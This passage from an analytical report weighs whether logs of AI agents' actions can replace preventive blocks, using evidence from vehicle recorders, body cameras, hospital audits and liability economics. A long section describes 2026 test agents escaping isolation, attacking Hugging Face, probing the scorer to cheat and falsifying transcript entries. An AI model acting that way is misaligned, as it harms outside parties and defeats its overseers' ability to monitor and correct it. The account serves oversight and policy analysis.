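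*SC Told* (Saxena, 2026) reports the AAIB's argument that witnesses become guarded or refuse to cooperate if they expect their statements to appear in court. The AAIB told the court that media speculation blaming the pilots had already made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". The AAIB was arguing against disclosure, so it had reason to stress the danger, but the effect is plausible. It is less clear that secrecy prevents it, since the speculation spread while the recordings were secret. The preliminary report paraphrased two remarks without naming the speakers, so people could speculate about them but had too little information to check their guesses.

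Victims' families made a similar complaint in The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims' kin seek black box data* (2026). Romin Vahora, who lost his brother, niece and aunt, asked why investigators had released part of the cockpit conversation if they never meant to release the data. He wants the raw data made public or given to the families or their lawyers, because they cannot tell from a summary whether the official account is accurate. Petitioners in the Supreme Court also object that several of the investigators come from India's aviation regulator, which is itself under scrutiny over the crash.

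US law tries to give courts access to the facts of an accident without turning safety investigators into witnesses for one side. Despite the ban on publishing cockpit audio, a judge can review a recording in private and release it to the parties in a lawsuit if they could not otherwise get a fair trial. The parties may not use the NTSB's report on the accident's probable cause as evidence in a suit for damages.

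The argument for secrecy is weaker for machine logs, because a delivery robot records its sensor readings whether or not a lawyer might see them. The log may also be the only evidence an injured person has of what an AI agent did. If only safety investigators could use it, victims would have to prove their case without the best evidence. Companies that have to pay for failures also have a stronger reason to learn from them.

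People decide what an autonomous system records. If any entry could support a lawsuit, a company's lawyers have a reason to recommend recording fewer fields and deleting logs sooner, and engineers have a reason to stop writing frank notes about near misses. AI models' reasoning traces can also become less revealing, because a developer that uses them to correct behaviour in training could teach its models to hide that behaviour.

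These objections apply much more to some records than to others. Lawmakers can require machines to record commands, sensor readings and tool calls, as Regulation 157 does for changes of control. They can then let both investigators and courts use those records. No law can require an engineer to voluntarily report a near miss, so interviews and voluntary reports need stronger protection. A worker's chat with an AI agent is harder to classify, because one message may contain both an instruction and an admission of a mistake. A judge could review such messages privately, as American judges do with cockpit audio, and release only the instruction.

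## When a record can stand in for prevention

The argument for recording still assumes that holding somebody to account makes harm less likely to recur, and that people can tolerate the harm done in the meantime. A record could make harm less likely because people behave better when they know they are being recorded, or because somebody reads the record after an incident and changes something. Researchers have tested both effects on drivers, police officers and hospital staff.

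### Drivers, police officers and hospital staff

The best result for recorders comes from vehicle fleets. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) compared 270 vehicles that had data recorders with 570 that did not. Over about 3,100 vehicle-years, the vehicles had 1,836 accidents, or roughly six a year for every ten vehicles. Wouters and Bos estimated that the recorders had reduced accidents by about 20%.

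That estimate is less certain than the number of accidents suggests. According to SWOV's *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents* (1997), a summary by the Dutch institute that ran the trial, the fleet owners volunteered and paid their own costs, so they may have cared more about safety than other owners. The researchers counted each fleet's accidents for at least a year before and after the recorders went in, which accounts for lasting differences between fleets but not for a safety campaign that an owner started at the same time. SWOV also reported "rather wide confidence intervals", and the effect varied between fleets.

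The trial did not test recording on its own either, because the owners could confront drivers with the data. Drivers may have been reacting to the prospect of being confronted.

Police body cameras have had less effect. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, to wear a camera or not, and followed them for at least seven months. They found very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force and on civilian complaints. Random assignment makes this study's design stronger than the fleet trial's. The study may still understate the effect of cameras, since officers without one often work beside officers who have one.

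Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*. On average, cameras were associated with 6.8% less use of force, but the uncertainty ranged from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Complaints fell by 16.6%, with uncertainty from 0.7% to 30.0%, which may be because officers behaved better or because people became less willing to complain. They also found signs that cameras reduce force more where officers have little choice about when to record. The theory behind cameras is that people behave better when they expect to be caught, and officers who can switch the camera off have less reason to expect that.

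A hospital trial tested the effect of acting on a record rather than only keeping one. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 staff at a large American medical centre, all flagged by its monitoring system for opening the files of patients they were not treating. On the night of the access, the hospital emailed 219 of them to say that it had identified the access and that unauthorised access violates privacy. It sent the other 225 nothing. Over the seven months of the trial, four of the warned staff (2%) opened files without authorisation again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

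The warned staff had learned that somebody was reading the log and had noticed them. The system recorded both groups in the same way, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so neither recording alone nor actual punishment can explain the difference between the groups.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but says that the hospital selected staff at random. Its description of the statistics mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to come from another study. One of its authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of access. Still, a gap between 2% and 40% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

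The trial provides no evidence about first offences, since all 444 employees had already broken the rule in a hospital that monitored them. Its results also suggest that blocking access to a single file would be a better remedy than a warning. Of the 326 further violations by unwarned staff, 313 involved the same patient as before. If the hospital had blocked each employee from that patient's file once the log revealed the first access, it would have prevented 96% of the repeats without affecting anyone's access to other patients' files.

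### Who learns from a machine's record

Drivers and nurses can change their behavior when they learn that somebody is reading the record. An AI model in use normally keeps the same weights (the numbers learned in training) even after it harms someone, so it will tend to repeat a mistake in similar circumstances until somebody retrains it, limits what it can do or withdraws it. An agent with a memory file may carry a correction into its next session, but other agents running the same model will not have that file.

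Deterrence therefore has to influence the company. The trials provide only indirect evidence of whether it does, because a company weighs the cost of a fix against what it expects to pay otherwise, and several people may each assume that someone else is reading the log.

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out when this pressure works, comparing making people pay for harm after it happens with setting safety rules beforehand. A log supports the first approach by helping to show who should pay, while a law that requires a block is an example of the second. For Shavell, the choice between them depends on who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to administer.

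Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because they can then choose the precautions that suit them. AI developers usually know more about their systems than a regulator does. But the argument for recording is based on behaviour that nobody foresaw, and a company cannot weigh a risk it has not thought of. The prospect of paying large damages might still lead it to search for such risks, or to set a general limit such as a spending cap.

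Ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a firm with £1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 2% chance of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £1 million, so a block that removes the risk for £100,000 is well worth buying. But the firm expects to pay only 2% of £1 million, or £20,000, so it would save money by leaving the block out. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if the insurer covers the full amount and charges more for riskier agents.

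A company may also escape paying because victims never discover what harmed them, or cannot prove it. If it expects to pay for one incident in four, a precaution that would prevent £100,000 of harm is worth only £25,000 to it. A log can raise that share, but only if victims or regulators can get hold of it. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) cites General Motors, which knew more than anyone else about the danger of a defect in its ignition switches but concealed it for ten years. The defect led to at least 124 deaths.

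Liability takes less work to administer than approval in advance, because courts and investigators act only after something goes wrong, whereas an approval step takes somebody's time on every action. This is an advantage of logs where incidents are rare and small. Shavell nevertheless concluded that neither approach was enough by itself and that society should generally use both.

### The cost of waiting for the first incident

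As an invented example, suppose a company expects its agent to cause ten similar incidents, each doing £H of harm. A block costs £50,000, including the value of the useful work it stops, and averts eight of them. A log costs £1,000. It cannot avert the first incident, but it gives the company a 50% chance of finding a fix that averts the other nine, so it averts 4.5 on average. If the company uses both, the block leaves two incidents and the log has a 50% chance of averting the second, so together they avert 8.5 on average. The choice depends on how much harm each incident does, what each option costs and how many incidents it averts.

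| Measure | Cost | Incidents that remain | Total cost if H is £100 | If H is £5,000 | If H is £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | 10 | £1,000 | £50,000 | £200,000 |
| Log | £1,000 | 5.5 | £1,550 | £28,500 | £111,000 |
| Block | £50,000 | 2 | £50,200 | £60,000 | £90,000 |
| Both | £51,000 | 1.5 | £51,150 | £58,500 | £81,000 |

The log saves 4.5H, so it is worth its £1,000 cost once H exceeds about £222. Adding the block averts another four incidents for £50,000, so it is worthwhile once H exceeds £12,500. Between those two values the log alone is cheapest, and above £12,500 using both is cheapest. The block alone is never cheapest, because any harm serious enough to justify a block also justifies spending another £1,000 on a log.

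The average of 4.5 combines two very different outcomes. The fix works half the time, and only one incident happens. Otherwise, all ten happen.

A more general formula shows what else the log's value depends on. Let N be the number of incidents expected, k the number that happen before somebody notices and attempts a fix, q the chance that the fix works, and r the share of the agent's copies that it reaches. If incidents are spread evenly across the copies, the log averts on average

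qr(N − k)

In the example, N is 10, k is 1, q is 0.5 and r is 1, so the log averts 4.5 incidents. If nobody notices the problem until the sixth incident, the log averts only two. The block alone then becomes the cheapest choice once H exceeds about £8,170, because it leaves only two incidents, too few for anyone to notice the problem and use the log.

With a single catastrophic incident, N and k are both 1, and the log prevents no harm, however good the fix would have been. Suppose the incident has a 1% chance of happening without the block, and the block would stop it 80% of the time. Then £50,000 is a reasonable price for the block if the incident would cause more than £6.25 million of harm.

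The totals also don't show who is harmed. A company that chooses the log alone saves £50,000, but the 5.5 incidents may happen to people who had no say in that choice. Even when the log gives the lowest total, those people could reasonably object unless someone compensates them.

A log can help avert a catastrophe if something smaller goes wrong first and somebody acts on that warning. OpenAI had several such warnings in the summer of 2026.

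### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they downloaded private data and four private code repositories. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws it is given, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. A researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked on METR's investigation.

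METR found from the records that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

METR could compare the contents of the message board with about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

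Attributing the attack took longer than the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the break-in. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by matching their records, nine days after the attack began.

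OpenAI had recorded the agents' actions throughout, but it investigated because of an alert set off by activity that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July a second alert showed that agents had gained administrator access to a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and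 agents found another way out the next day.

This sequence is evidence against the premise that a record makes harm less likely to recur. People found a failure in the log and investigated it, but their fix lasted about a day of testing. They had repaired particular weaknesses, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

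### What the agents wanted

OpenAI says the agents attacked to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want information about how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents already believed their task had no legitimate solution. They had also worked out how to produce the code that proves success, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

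Under either explanation, the agents were trying to get a passing score, so removing impossible tasks should help. The difference matters for other remedies, because hiding the solutions would do little to discourage an agent that is looking for the scorer's design.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings fit the second claim better than the first. In their reasoning traces, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. A trace can leave out what caused an act, so the traces are better evidence of what the agents recognised than of why they joined.

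Believing that a scorer would read their transcripts changed how the agents behaved but did not make them obey the rules. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two organizations may be referring to different logs.

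A driver who fears the recorder can drive more slowly or disconnect it. The fleet trial measured the benefit of recorders that drivers mostly could not disconnect. An AI agent's log needs the same protection against being turned off, or the expectation of an audit will not help.

### What stayed uncertain

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts because they could not read them all themselves. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the researchers took some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

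METR's remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reviewed its own training records and found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. This is a plausible explanation, but no outsider has confirmed it. The Decoder reports that METR estimated a full investigation, including causes in training, could take weeks or months. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so METR could not run it again to test an explanation.

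Withdrawing the model took time. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed at first. All these copies were on the company's own systems.

Prevention might well have worked better. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding agent. In preliminary results, the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both findings are the company's own. These safeguards may also interfere with a test of what a model can do at its most dangerous, in which case the test has to rely more on strong isolation.

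The Hugging Face attack was discovered quickly compared with another incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of it until August, when a 30-day log would already have expired.

### Rules about records

The transcripts METR received included timestamps for the start and end of each run but not for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the researchers had to estimate them.

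Cooper and Levy warned of gaps in the logs of self-driving cars. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wanted vehicles to record all information relevant to an incident. But logging uses computing power that the car also needs for driving, so a car that logs too much may react more slowly. Manufacturers therefore have to leave something out. Cooper and Levy argue that regulators must set specific logging standards in advance if they want to assign responsibility reliably after a crash.

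A self-driving car's sensors sometimes disagree, and the car has to choose between waiting for a more accurate picture and acting quickly on a poor one. Some of the resulting errors are unavoidable, so a manufacturer could blame them for a crash that a software bug caused. To tell the two apart, investigators need a record of how much the sensors disagreed and for how long. A manufacturer that hopes to use this excuse has little reason to keep that record voluntarily.

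Computing power is less of a constraint for most AI agents, but the conclusion still applies to them, because a company that chooses which fields to log can leave out any that might embarrass it.

Cooper and Levy contrast two American regulators. The Food and Drug Administration generally requires trials before a company may sell a new drug, whereas NHTSA lets manufacturers certify their own cars and relies mainly on recalls. Recording might be a way to extend NHTSA's approach to AI, but a recall needs evidence of a defect, and a regulator that has set no logging standard may have to ask the manufacturer for whatever records it had happened to keep.

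### Conditions for relying on a record

In the invented example, at least one incident always happens despite the log, so somebody has to be able to undo the harm. A bank can return a mistaken payment, and a company with a backup can restore a deleted database. But nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file that an intruder has downloaded.

Somebody also has to notice the harm quickly. Until they do, further incidents pile up, and reversible harm may become permanent because a fraudster spends the money or the last good backup expires. Nian and colleagues include the delay between a violation and its discovery in their measures of a log, but they treat it as a sign of audit quality, not a requirement, so a system can count as auditable however long the delay. That is reasonable if the log is meant to assign blame eventually, but a long delay can defeat the purpose of a log used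 in place of a block.

Reversing the action may still leave the victim worse off. A customer whose account was empty for a week may have missed a rent payment, even though the bank returned all the money. To be compensated, the victim must be able to show whose system caused the loss, and that company or its insurer must have enough money to cover it. The prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to look for a fix. No payment is adequate for some harms, such as a death.

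Finally, the fix has to reach every copy. The provider of a hosted model can replace it for all customers at once, although a company can overlook a copy even on its own machines, as OpenAI did. If people have downloaded the model and run it themselves, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The fix must also cover whatever the faulty system left behind. Withdrawing the first model would not have prevented what happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access.

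A record can stand in for a preventive measure when all of these conditions hold for every action the measure would have stopped, including the most harmful. The attack on Hugging Face did not meet most of these conditions. The agents copied private data, attribution took nine days, and the last known copy of the model ran for another nine days.

A company can meet the conditions by first restricting what the agent can do. Suppose a shop's agent may issue refunds of up to £50 each and £500 a day in total, and may draft emails but not send them. A wrong refund costs the shop itself a small sum and shows up in the daily accounts, and the shop can suspend the agent the same evening. The shop can reasonably drop the approval step for refunds and rely on the log. If it removed the daily limit or let the agent email customers directly, it would have to reconsider whether the log was enough.
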